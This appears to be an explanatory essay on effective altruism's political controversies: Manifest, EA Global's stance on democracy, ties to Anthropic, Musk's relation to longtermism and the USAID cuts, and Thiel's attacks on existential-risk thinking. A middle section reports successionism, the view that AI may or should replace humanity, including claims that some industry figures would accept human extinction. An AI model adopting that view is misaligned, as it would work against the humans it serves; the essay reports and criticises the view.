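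In an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, The Guardian reported that events at Lighthaven brought start-up founders together with "people linked to eugenics and scientific racism". It also reported that FTX's administrators wanted back almost $5 million that they alleged had helped to buy the property. In a reply published by Quillette (2024), an attendee found the report shabby and remembered a gathering of people interested in ideas, with a lively debate on AI safety and a lecture on calculus. The Guardian had made errors, and many rationalists and effective altruists discussed little besides those errors. In *Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties*, one forum member complained that this let them avoid the unrebutted allegation that the conference had hosted people with ties to racist groups. The same member wanted Hanania "nowhere near" the movement's events.

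In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024), Austin Chen, one of the festival's organisers, conceded that they had invited a handful of controversial speakers but considered the event a great success. Attendees rated their likelihood of recommending it to a friend at an average of 9.0 out of 10. One attendee found people friendly, but wrote in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* that the speakers had attracted a crowd mainly interested in eugenics and "human biodiversity", a euphemism for claims about innate differences between races. By this account, few attendees were effective altruists.

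The size of that crowd is hard to estimate. In *Our sessions and guests were mostly not controversial*, forum members counted 279 sign-ups for the sessions that one of them had classed as controversial, out of about 7,000 for the whole festival, or 4 percent. The classification was tentative for at least one session. Sign-ups also don't reflect what people said in the corridors, which was much of what upset attendees. A Black attendee who had almost stayed away because of Hanania described walking past as someone asked Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains". This attendee still preferred a culture that allowed such conversations, and had briefly explained their objections to someone who ran a Twitter account similar to Hanania's.

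Some effective altruists wanted a rule about who could be invited to events. One suggested excluding anyone who had written for a white nationalist website and had not convincingly repented. Such a rule could be applied without defining "eugenics", a word that covers both forced sterilisation and embryo screening by willing parents, which some mainstream philosophers defend. Opponents replied that organisers should invite whomever they like. They feared that policing other people's events would discourage unusual ideas, and noted that much early thinking about AI had come from people who made others uncomfortable.

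Of these disputes, this one most resembled an ordinary argument between left and right about whom to give a platform, though many of Manifest's defenders were liberals who disliked Hanania's views. They were also right that Manifest did not belong to effective altruism and that the movement's organisations had no say over its guest list. Those organisations could, however, have stopped booking Lighthaven or stated publicly that the festival was not theirs.

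The argument seems to have ended without an agreed rule. In an August 2024 post, JSc was still asking effective altruists to condemn race science outright, and admitted being ashamed to mention the movement at parties. JSc saw Bostrom's email, the Swedish letter and Manifest as a single trend towards tolerating racism, but the three cases differ. Bostrom repudiated words he had written as a student, and the Future of Life Institute turned down the grant before any journalist called. Manifest was the only case in which the people responsible knew what they were doing and defended it afterwards. The post received a net score of just 7, though readers may have been tired of the subject by then.

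### Democracy at EA Global San Francisco

In 2026 effective altruists argued about whether their own conferences were avoiding politics. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a conference series called EA Global. A landscape builder from Toronto, who had recently begun protesting against anti-immigration rallies, attended the San Francisco event and then asked on the EA Forum why hardly anyone at the conference talked about fascism.

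In his opening talk, Toby Ord had compared the approach of very advanced AI to climbing a mountain into cloud, where no single step takes the climber from clear air into fog. The Toronto member thought that countries slide into authoritarian rule in the same way, so people who wait for an unmistakable sign will act too late. The writer asked readers to decide in advance what specific event would make them treat the danger as a priority, and also made the longtermist argument that a regime that entrenches itself could last a very long time. The writer expected objections that the subject was partisan and hard to measure, and that money might do more good elsewhere.

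One member replied that the silence was deliberate. According to this member, the Centre had refused to allow any talks or events on democracy in San Francisco, citing section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts charities from tax if they stay out of election campaigns. The member and some colleagues had therefore organised an unofficial "Democracy Unconference" nearby. It was well attended, although they had decided on it only two weeks ahead and invited people individually by private message. The Toronto member learned of it only while writing the post.

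The legal reason, as reported, is weak. American law bars charities from supporting candidates but allows them to discuss policy, and a session on how democracies decline need not mention a candidate. The organiser of the side event suspected that the Centre was afraid of angering the Trump administration, and another member called it "cowardly and nontransparent". Someone who worked at the Centre, but had not helped to set the policy, reportedly thought that it came from scrambling rather than strategy. All of this comes from the Centre's critics, and the Centre may well describe its reasons differently. If the Centre was afraid, it soon had some reason to be, because senior officials were denouncing the movement by name within the year.

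Members disagreed about the Centre's caution mainly on tactical grounds. Even the organiser of the side event was willing to accept that caution, as long as other groups took the political risks and nobody mistook the movement's public statements for what its members really thought. The term "anti-fascism" divided people along more familiar political lines. One commenter agreed that authoritarianism was a real danger but objected that anti-fascist activists watch only one side of politics and are often just as fascist. Another replied that authoritarian communists are a fringe with no prospect of power, whereas the Trump administration already held power.

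### Are effective altruists too close to AI companies?

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Connor Williams accused the effective altruism movement of being too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future (*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, 2026). Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

Effective altruism is tied to Anthropic through both money and staff. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that the sale created many millionaires and billionaires among Anthropic's staff, some of them effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. People also move between the movement's funders and the company. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving the grant-maker after almost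 seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If the movement comes to depend on donors whose fortunes are in Anthropic shares, its organisations will have a financial reason not to campaign for a halt to AI development, however sincere their staff are.

Jacobin makes a similar charge from the socialist left. By its count, nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. If these figures are right, catastrophic risk has overtaken global health at the movement's largest funder. Jacobin argues that much of the money merely supports a circle of researchers and activists who already know one another, and that AI safety can no longer be a neglected cause when investors value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion.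 But the valuation doesn't show that AI safety is well funded, because Anthropic is a company that sells AI and spends only a small part of its money on making AI safe. Jacobin argues more convincingly that research meant for safety often makes AI more capable too. Training models on human feedback, for example, has made them more useful and therefore more profitable.

Williams's charge about handing over the future concerns what is sometimes called successionism, the view that AI may or even should replace humanity. Two months earlier, in the same magazine, Hendrycks (2026) had warned in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. A utilitarian might reason that if welfare matters equally whoever has it, and conscious digital minds could be far happier and more numerous than people, then a future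 without humans might contain more of what matters. Habryka raised this question in 2023 when he asked whether artificial minds would count equally.

But most effective altruists who worry about extinction want to prevent it, and people can care about the welfare of AI systems without wanting them to take over. Some people in the industry do hold the extreme view. At an AI symposium in Manhattan, a researcher from a major company told a journalist that it would be acceptable if humans did not survive. No one knows how common this view is among effective altruists. The 2024 surveys give some indirect evidence that it is uncommon, since most alignment researchers then wanted a pause or a dramatic slowdown.

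Defenders of AI safety have mostly answered a cruder accusation than Williams's, that warnings about AI are a trick to raise share prices or to win regulations that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026) rebutted that accusation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a month before Williams wrote. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without ties to companies, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He also notes that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it does not answer Williams, because people who sincerely fear AI can still be too close to the companies building it to oppose them.

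Effective altruists also disagree about whether AI should define the movement. The essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes people in AI safety who expect effective altruism to fade away, and others who would return to global health, animal welfare and giving. It recommends that effective altruists instead help prepare society for AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Someone with Williams's worries could see that as accepting a future the movement should be trying to stop. The disagreement has little to do with left and right. A socialist magazine and an AI safety researcher such as Hendrycks can both distrust the movement's allies in the industry, even though they agree on little else.

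## What did Elon Musk take from longtermism?

Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, has much looser ties to effective altruism than Anthropic's founders do. He shares longtermists' concern for humanity's survival over millions of years, has praised two of their best-known authors, and gave early money to AI safety. But he disagrees with most longtermists about how to reduce the risks. In 2025 he also helped close the US government's aid agency, which funded the kind of health programmes that effective altruists have long supported.

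### Gifts, praise and a text message

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (reprinted in The New York Times, 2018). Five months later he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). CSER (2015), a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, welcomed the gift and named Musk as one of its advisers.

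The institute used the money to fund 37 projects, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. One received $136,000 to study how people could keep control of AI weapons. Musk and Open Philanthropy also jointly funded a £1 million grant to the Cambridge centre and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). In August 2015 Musk joined Bostrom, Nate Soares and the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a panel at EA Global about effective altruism and AI. He helped found OpenAI that year. In January 2017, according to The New York Times, he and Bostrom sat on a nine-person panel about superintelligence at a Future of Life Institute retreat.

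On 29 March 2022, when Musk was thinking of buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him on behalf of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose philanthropic fund MacAskill advised. He wrote that Bankman-Fried had also thought of buying Twitter and "making it better for the world", and he proposed a "joint effort" (Fortune, 2022). Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". A second Fortune article (2022) gives the sum under discussion as $3–8 billion. Bankman-Fried backed off after a phone call with Musk, according to Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022). Nothing in the exchange suggests that Musk was interested in longtermism.

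That August, Musk recommended MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and called it "a close match for my philosophy". *The Conversation* compared this remark with his record and found it hard to say how close the match was.

Also in 2022, Musk shared a link to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* with the comment "Likely the most important paper ever written", according to a 2025 feature in Deccan Herald. He did not say which part of the paper had impressed him. Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, means losing the potential for more than 10 trillion human lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If the opportunity to settle space lasts a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as starting ten million years sooner.

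### Mars as insurance

Musk calls a colony on Mars "life insurance of life collectively". He argues that a nuclear war or a meteor could destroy civilisation on Earth, and that a colony would outlast it only if it were already self-sufficient. He therefore sees settling Mars as urgent. At Davos in January 2026 he added that humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*. If so, human extinction would leave the universe without intelligent life.

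Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill agree that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Bostrom and Ord also hope that humanity will eventually settle other worlds. They differ from Musk mainly on whether a Mars colony is a good way to reduce the risk of extinction now.

MacAskill thinks the arguments for a backup on Mars are "very bad". In Mounk's November 2025 interview, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he says a refuge on the seabed, underground or in Antarctica would be much cheaper and much easier to live in. He also thinks that by the time people could build a thriving civilisation on Mars, they would already have faced the most dangerous new technologies. If they had survived those, they would probably be fine without the colony. He knows of no effective altruist who has thought settling Mars should be a priority.

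Ord's estimates support the same conclusion. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, a figure he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He attributed most of that risk to AI, at about 1 in 10, and engineered pandemics, at about 1 in 30. He put all natural risks combined, including asteroids, at about 1 in 10,000. A Mars colony would protect well against an asteroid, but an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too. Distance would help more against a pandemic, but a sealed refuge on Earth would also help.

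Musk's motive has met with more sympathy at Oxford. When The Economist called his fear of extinction misplaced, the Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary* asked whether the magazine's reasoning was at fault. Wanting a backup for civilisation is reasonable, and a permanent colony might be valuable in the very long run. The claim that colonising Mars is urgent is much harder to defend. Even Robert Zubrin, president of the Mars Society, to which Musk gave $5,000 in 2001, calls Musk's colonisation plan "nuts" and would rather go to Mars for the science and the challenge.

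Musk has become less consistent about it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Has Changed His Mission Statement* describes him wavering between Mars and the Moon, and quotes him telling investors that Tesla's mission is now "amazing abundance".

### Falling birth rates

In 2022 Musk wrote that population collapse was "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". He is a pronatalist, meaning he thinks people should have more children and that falling birth rates are a grave problem. He had fathered 13 children by 2025 and encourages others to have large families.

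In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also worries about falling birth rates, so Musk does overlap with longtermist writing on this subject. MacAskill reasons that a shrinking population has fewer researchers and so makes fewer discoveries. Technological progress might then stall at a dangerous point, when people can already engineer deadly viruses but cannot yet defend against them. The longer humanity stayed at that point, the more likely a catastrophe would become.

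MacAskill worries about a long stagnation, whereas Musk has said that without new humans "there's no humanity". Extinction through low birth rates would be extremely slow. If women everywhere had an average of 1.5 children, each generation would be about 71 percent as large as the one before. The population would take about 20 generations, or 600 years, to fall from 8 billion to 10 million, which would leave a lot of time for birth rates to recover. When MacAskill listed the main catastrophic risks for Mounk, he named pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

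Musk's forecasts about AI also weaken his case. He expects robots to be more productive than anything the world has seen, and if machines can do most of the work and research, a smaller population need not cause stagnation.

Musk departs furthest from longtermism when he writes about race. In January 2026 he amplified posts about the decline of white majorities, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Anthropic AI Models 'Evil' Amid Race Posts*. Longtermists hold that future people's welfare matters equally whoever they are, so on their view a change in a population's racial make-up is not a loss.

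### Fear of AI, and building it

For years, Musk's view of the danger of AI was close to Bostrom's. In 2023 he said that AI far smarter than any human was "potentially the most pressing" existential risk. Two years later he told Senator Ted Cruz that there was a 20 percent chance of robots annihilating humanity and an 80 percent chance of "extreme prosperity for all". His figure for annihilation is higher than Ord's estimate for AI.

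Bostrom's main fear was that a very capable machine would pursue a badly chosen goal too literally. Told to make people smile, for example, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Musk has made this argument political. In February 2025 he said that the greatest existential danger was "the woke mind virus" in AI, because a powerful system told to prevent misgendering might decide to kill everyone. His example has the same structure as Bostrom's, but Bostrom's argument applies to any badly chosen goal, whatever its politics. In February 2026 Musk accused Anthropic's AI of hating white people, Asians, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil".

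Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. The anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman sees a paradox in technology leaders who warn about superintelligent AI while building it. The same paradox applies to Anthropic and the many effective altruists who work there, so building advanced AI doesn't by itself separate Musk from longtermists. In August 2026 he was still explaining why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, couldn't make sense of his reason.

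Musk paid for 37 AI safety projects in 2015, but he now seems to think little of safety teams. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a review of a long interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the situation at xAI "quite bad" and said the former safety team had left. Musk responded that such teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI safety is everyone's job.

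Zvi also got the impression that Musk did not much mind whether humans survived, as long as conscious and intelligent AIs did. If so, Musk has moved towards successionism, which would be hard to reconcile with his insistence on having more children.

### Simulation talk

Musk has often said that we may be living in a computer simulation, an idea that comes from a 2003 argument by Bostrom. If a fraction *f* of civilisations like ours eventually run *N* detailed simulations each of people like us, and each simulation has about as many people as one real history, then the share of such people who live in simulations is *fN*/(*fN* + 1). If one civilisation in a thousand runs a million simulations, the share is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 percent.

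Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run simulations, almost none choose to run them, or we almost certainly live in one. Musk went further than Bostrom in 2016 by endorsing the third possibility, putting the odds that we live in the original reality at one in billions. In a 2002 paper on existential risk, Bostrom had also listed the shutdown of a simulation among the ways humanity might end. But nobody knows what to do about that danger, and it has had almost no effect on what longtermists fund.

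### Trump and the Department of Government Efficiency

Musk explained his politics in the same language of survival. In August 2024 he told Donald Trump that he was endorsing him because civilisation had reached a "fork in the road". The following spring he said that an election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court might affect "the entire destiny of humanity". According to the feature in Deccan Herald, whatever threat Musk is fighting becomes existential by definition. Ord and Bostrom use the word more narrowly, and a state court election hardly fits their definition.

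From January to May 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump set up to cut federal spending. Musk had aimed to save $2 trillion, but shortly before he left, the savings on paper were only $165 billion. His most consequential target was the US Agency for International Development (USAID). In early February he wrote, "We spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper." The agency paid for HIV treatment, malaria prevention and food aid in poor countries.

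Whatever Musk took from longtermism, it does not explain the closure of USAID. Someone could use strong longtermism to argue that aid to people alive today matters little next to the future of civilisation, and Musk has long described his own wealth in similar terms. In 2017 he told a Tesla lawyer that he wanted more pay only so that he could spend as much as possible on "minimizing existential risk" by going to Mars. But he did not defend the aid cuts this way. The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed* reports that he said USAID was full of "fraud and graft". He also told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the West's "fundamental weakness" was empathy. Nor did DOGE move the money to preventing extinction.

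### How many people will the aid cuts kill?

Musk says the cuts have killed nobody. In March 2025 he said of what was then a pause in funding, "No one has died" (The Japan Times, 2025). Two months later he called Bill Gates a liar for saying that the cuts endangered children (Fortune, 2025). In 2026, after Representative Ro Khanna accused him of possibly sentencing a large number of children to death, Musk replied that there was "not even a single dead child" and that his critics could not give one name. The columnist Nicholas Kristof gave several names, including that of Jibia, a ten-year-old Ugandan girl whose clinic had run out of $2 bednets because of the cuts.

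Individual cases like hers are enough to refute Musk, but only models can estimate the total.

- Brooke Nichols, an infectious-disease researcher at Boston University, estimated the deaths that had already occurred by May 2025. Her figure became widely known when the singer Bono cited it, as described in The Irish Times' *Bono criticises USAid cuts in lengthy interview with podcaster Joe Rogan* (2025).
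- Donald Moynihan, who studies public administration, cites a counter of deaths per hour in a paper that the Ford School's *Moynihan on the death of USAID* summarises.
- Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, published a forecast of the projected cuts to five programmes. Its forecasters gave ranges to show how uncertain they were.
- A study in The Lancet estimated how many deaths USAID's funding had prevented from 2001 to 2021, then calculated how many more people would die without it. Patheos' *Millions of people dead. On purpose* quotes a news report of the result.

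| Estimate | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nichols, in The Irish Times | To May 2025 | About 300,000 |
| Counter cited by Moynihan, in Ford School | Per hour | 103, or about 900,000 a year |
| Five programmes, in Asterisk | One year | 483,000 to 1.14 million |
| Five programmes, in Asterisk | Five years | 1.48 to 6.24 million |
| The Lancet, in Patheos | Five years | About 14 million (range 8.5 to 19.7 million) |

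The Lancet figure is the best known and the least certain. It averages 2.8 million deaths a year, more than twice the top of Asterisk's range for the first year. Part of the difference is that the Lancet study covers the whole agency. But countries that received more American money may also have had more help from other donors or better health policies. If the study did not fully separate these influences, its estimate of the lives USAID saved is too high. The Asterisk forecast is easier to check because it estimates deaths for each programme, though it leaves out the agency's other work.

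The most defensible estimate for the first year is between about half a million and a little over a million deaths. The five-year figures depend much more on whether the aid cuts last and whether other governments replace the funding. In *The many tragedies of ending US aid*, the economist Tim Harford (2025) thought there was already a case for adding the Trump administration to the short list of governments whose actions have killed more than a million people.

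Musk's defenders also dispute who is to blame for deaths from the foreign aid cuts. *Did Elon Musk Kill Millions?* (Heretical Insights) rejects the charge that he sentenced millions to death, and points out that foreign aid is often wasteful. Other conservatives say that failing to save people is not killing them, or else anyone who doesn't donate to an effective charity would be a killer. *The Twitter Foreign Aid Madness* replies that deaths count against a policy even though they don't settle whether it is a good one. Abruptly stopping medicine that people already depend on is also morally different from never offering help. Still, Trump's administration shares the responsibility with Musk.

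Effective altruist organisations could replace only a small part of the lost American funding. GiveWell made emergency grants to affected health programmes, and Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save, which advise donors, raised a rapid-response fund. MacAskill says in Harris's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026) that the whole movement now directs close to $2 billion a year, whereas USAID had spent tens of billions.

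### What the philosophers and Musk say now

After the cuts, MacAskill criticised Musk in an email quoted in Deccan Herald. "Longtermism isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures", he wrote. He added that the best way to protect the future is to maintain international cooperation, and that Musk was dismantling the institutions that make it possible. This objection is longtermist as well as humanitarian, because countries need to cooperate to contain a pandemic. When Sam Harris raised Musk and USAID in March 2026, MacAskill called the growing cynicism about aid "a terrible shame" that would probably lead to hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths.

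Peter Singer said more bluntly that anyone who was altruistic at all would have paid more attention to the cuts' effect on hundreds of millions of people. Ord seems to have said little about Musk in public. Max Tegmark, whose institute received the $10 million, was the most favourable. He conceded that people could quibble about Musk's methods and politics, but said that Musk's concern for the long-term future had not changed.

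Musk's recent remarks have been about charity in general more than effective altruism. In July 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu challenged him to pledge his fortune of about $1 trillion to charity by 2036, since Musk believes AI will make money irrelevant by then. Acemoglu wanted an impartial body to approve the charities as "effective and non-ideological", according to Fortune (2026). The same day Musk suggested he would give a lot of money away before it became worthless, as Novak (2026) reports in *How Much Charity Would It Take for People to Like Elon Musk?*. In August he agreed with a cryptocurrency executive that many charities are a net liability to the world, according to Zazoom's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026). Effective altruists also think many charities do little good, but they respond by looking for better ones.

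Musk has never said that he is an effective altruist or a longtermist. Bostrom, whose work Musk has praised most highly, takes no credit for Musk's views and describes him as "not a follower of any one particular school of thought". The record supports this description, since Musk was already supporting Mars exploration in 2001, long before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism". He seems to have found in longtermist books a respectable statement of things he already believed.

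## How have other investors and politicians used or rejected longtermist ideas?

Few other investors on the American right have praised longtermists as Musk has, and the two best known, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, now attack them. Thiel funded early research on AI risk but has since portrayed Bostrom and Yudkowsky as agents of the Antichrist. Andreessen counts the idea of existential risk among the enemies of progress. In Britain, Conservative politicians took up warnings about existential risk without adopting the rest of longtermism. Most funding for longtermist work came from donors outside the tech right.

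### Thiel's early money

Thiel was funding work on AI risk years before Musk recommended *Superintelligence*. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first hoped to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, but then decided it would be dangerous unless somebody worked out how to give it good goals. Thiel helped launch the institute's Singularity Summit in 2006, and his foundation gave MIRI about $1.6 million in total, according to MIRI's donor list. In 2013 Thiel gave a keynote at an Effective Altruism Summit.

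Thiel explained the break in a speech at the Oxford Union in January 2023, complaining that the people around the institute had turned from transhumanists, who want to overcome ageing and other biological limits with technology, into Luddites. He still has transhumanist hopes. When Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him in 2025 whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time, said yes, and then said he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies. Thiel seems to have funded the institute because he hoped for a radically better future, and to have lost interest when its researchers concluded that pursuing that future might kill everyone.

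### Donors outside the tech right

Jaan Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and drew the opposite conclusion. He helped found the Cambridge centre for existential risk in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so Williams's complaint about ties to AI companies applies to him too. But in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking AI labs to pause training the most powerful models for six months, which was hardly in his interest as an investor.

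Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna came to effective altruism through an interest in global poverty. Tuna read Peter Singer and then met the founders of GiveWell, and the couple still fund bednets and campaigns against factory farming as well as AI safety. Their giving fits weak longtermism much better than strong longtermism.

Sam Bankman-Fried spent more on politics than on most of his longtermist causes, and he gave to both American parties. In 2020 he gave about $5 million to groups supporting Joe Biden. Before the 2022 elections he gave around $40 million under his own name, nearly all of it to Democrats and their allies. More than $10 million went to help Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked on pandemics and AI policy, in an Oregon Democratic primary that Flynn lost badly.

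After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried told the interviewer Tiffany Fong that he had given Republicans about as much as Democrats, but secretly, because he thought reporters would object. The known Republican gifts include about $24 million from Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, who later pleaded guilty to making unlawful political contributions. A third executive, Nishad Singh, gave about $8 million, mostly to Democrats. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations. The three men's known gifts add up to about $72 million, at least $28 million less than the alleged total. If all of the difference went to Republicans, the two parties would have received roughly equal amounts, so his claim is possible but unproven.

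Sam Bankman-Fried and his brother lobbied for pandemic prevention, a standard longtermist cause, but he also wanted favourable rules for cryptocurrency. According to Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite*, he planned to give the Republican Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, $15–30 million to help defeat candidates close to Trump, and looked into paying Trump not to run again. His spending on Republicans is therefore weak evidence that he sympathised with the right, and more clearly shows how a donor who reasons by expected value can justify buying influence wherever he can.

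### British Conservatives

Dominic Cummings, who ran the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union and was Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 to November 2020, knew the subject better than any of the elected politicians. In March 2019 he put "nuclear/AGI safety" in the title of a long blog post, and a few days later he wrote another warning that laboratory accidents could start a pandemic. In May 2020 he told reporters that he had written about the threat of coronaviruses the year before, but archived copies show that he had added the passage on coronaviruses to that post only in April 2020. Cummings shared longtermists' list of dangers and their respect for forecasting, but his case rested mainly on how badly governments handle disasters and did not depend on any claim about the welfare of people in the distant future.

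In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2021, Boris Johnson used a comparison from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. He said that the average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humans had existed for about 200,000, which makes humanity 16 on the scale of an 80-year life. He then quoted Ord, who thinks humanity is just old enough to get itself into serious trouble. The comparison is longtermist because it presents humanity as having most of its life ahead of it.

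But Johnson was preparing to host a climate summit in Glasgow, and he used Ord's ideas to argue for cutting emissions. In the same book, Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Johnson borrowed Ord's comparison of humanity to a reckless adolescent but left out his ranking of the dangers. Such selective borrowing is ordinary in politics, and Ord also wants governments to act on climate change.

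On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted in a speech a statement by hundreds of AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He immediately added that people need not lose sleep over it, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also set up the government body now called the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

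Some critics thought the summit gave too much attention to extinction. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, in London for the summit, asked in a speech whether the threat is not existential for an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Her complaint is common in AI ethics. Sunak could have replied that governments can work on both problems, and the declaration does mention bias and privacy. He did not need longtermism to justify the summit, since the danger to people alive today was reason enough to test the models. In October 2025 Sunak became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft and said he would give the salary to charity.

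### Organised pronatalists

The American couple Simone and Malcolm Collins lead the best-known pronatalist organisation, the Pronatalist Foundation. They have links to both the tech right and the donors around effective altruism. Simone Collins used to manage Dialog, a private club that Thiel co-founded, and she ran for Pennsylvania's legislature as a Republican in 2024. The Guardian reported that Tallinn gave their foundation almost half a million dollars in 2022. The couple were also guests at Manifest in 2024.

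The Collinses share longtermists' interest in whose values will shape the distant future, but they expect large families to determine the outcome. They have calculated that if they have eight children, and their descendants do the same for eleven generations, they will have more living descendants than there are people today. The arithmetic is correct, since 8<sup>11</sup> is about 8.6 billion, but the result depends on no descendant marrying another and on nearly all of them having eight children for some three centuries. This is a poor way to pass on one's values, because children of very large families often choose to have smaller ones.

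Other pronatalists have less in common with longtermists. In December 2023, Kevin Dolan held the first Natal Conference in Austin, where people from technology companies met religious conservatives who want to restore traditional families. Many of these conservatives care about the future of a nation or a faith, whereas longtermists count everyone's welfare equally. The Collinses also promote screening embryos for traits such as intelligence, which many religious pronatalists reject. The known links between pronatalism and effective altruism are mainly one donor's money and some shared social events, which do not show that effective altruists as a group support pronatalism.

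### Thiel's case against existential risk

Thiel set out his argument most fully in an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He began with two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charming Antichrist takes over the world. Neither author explains how, but Thiel thinks anyone living after 1945 can. People now fear weapons that could destroy everything, so an Antichrist could take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising safety.

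His interviewer, Peter Robinson, gave a modern example from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom suggests that some future invention might let a small group destroy civilisation, and that preventing this could require very effective policing and global governance. Thiel applied this to AI, saying that a world government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to prevent anyone from programming a dangerous system. People could not escape such a government by moving abroad, and he suspected its taxes would be high.

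Thiel accepts that technologies are dangerous but believes it is "even more dangerous not to do them", because in a society without growth people can gain only at one another's expense, which makes politics nastier and more authoritarian. He also complains that people who talk about existential risks are "very selective", since they fear nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI but not a permanent world dictatorship. He would worry about all of these, but more about the dictatorship "because no one's worried about it".

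Effective altruists reason in a similar way, looking for large problems that other people neglect. But his premise is false. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed both a repressive global regime and a misguided world government that stops technological progress. In 2008 he co-edited a book on global catastrophes that included a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan about permanent totalitarianism. Thiel can fairly say that longtermists have spent much less on this danger than on AI, but they were writing about it long before his lectures.

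Thiel also told the Hoover Institution that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, "as an effective altruist, all of those kinds of things". He thinks charity becomes sinister when the state takes it over. In his view, the Good Samaritan is right to help a stranger, but a state that forces everyone to be a Good Samaritan does something close to the opposite. Most effective altruists give their own money, so this part of his argument applies mainly to those who lobby governments.

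### The lectures of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Several news organisations obtained recordings or transcripts, and *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, follows his argument through the whole series. In the first lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Gizmodo quotes the examples he gave there, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, and notes in its headline that Thiel had funded Yudkowsky. In the second lecture he added Bostrom and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

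The charge about world government is partly true. Since 2023, Yudkowsky has called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems, which governments would enforce with air strikes on secret data centres if necessary. That would take far more international policing than exists today. But he wants to stop only one technology and has otherwise been enthusiastic about science for decades. Bostrom's claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is conditional, and he discusses at length how a surveillance state could go wrong.

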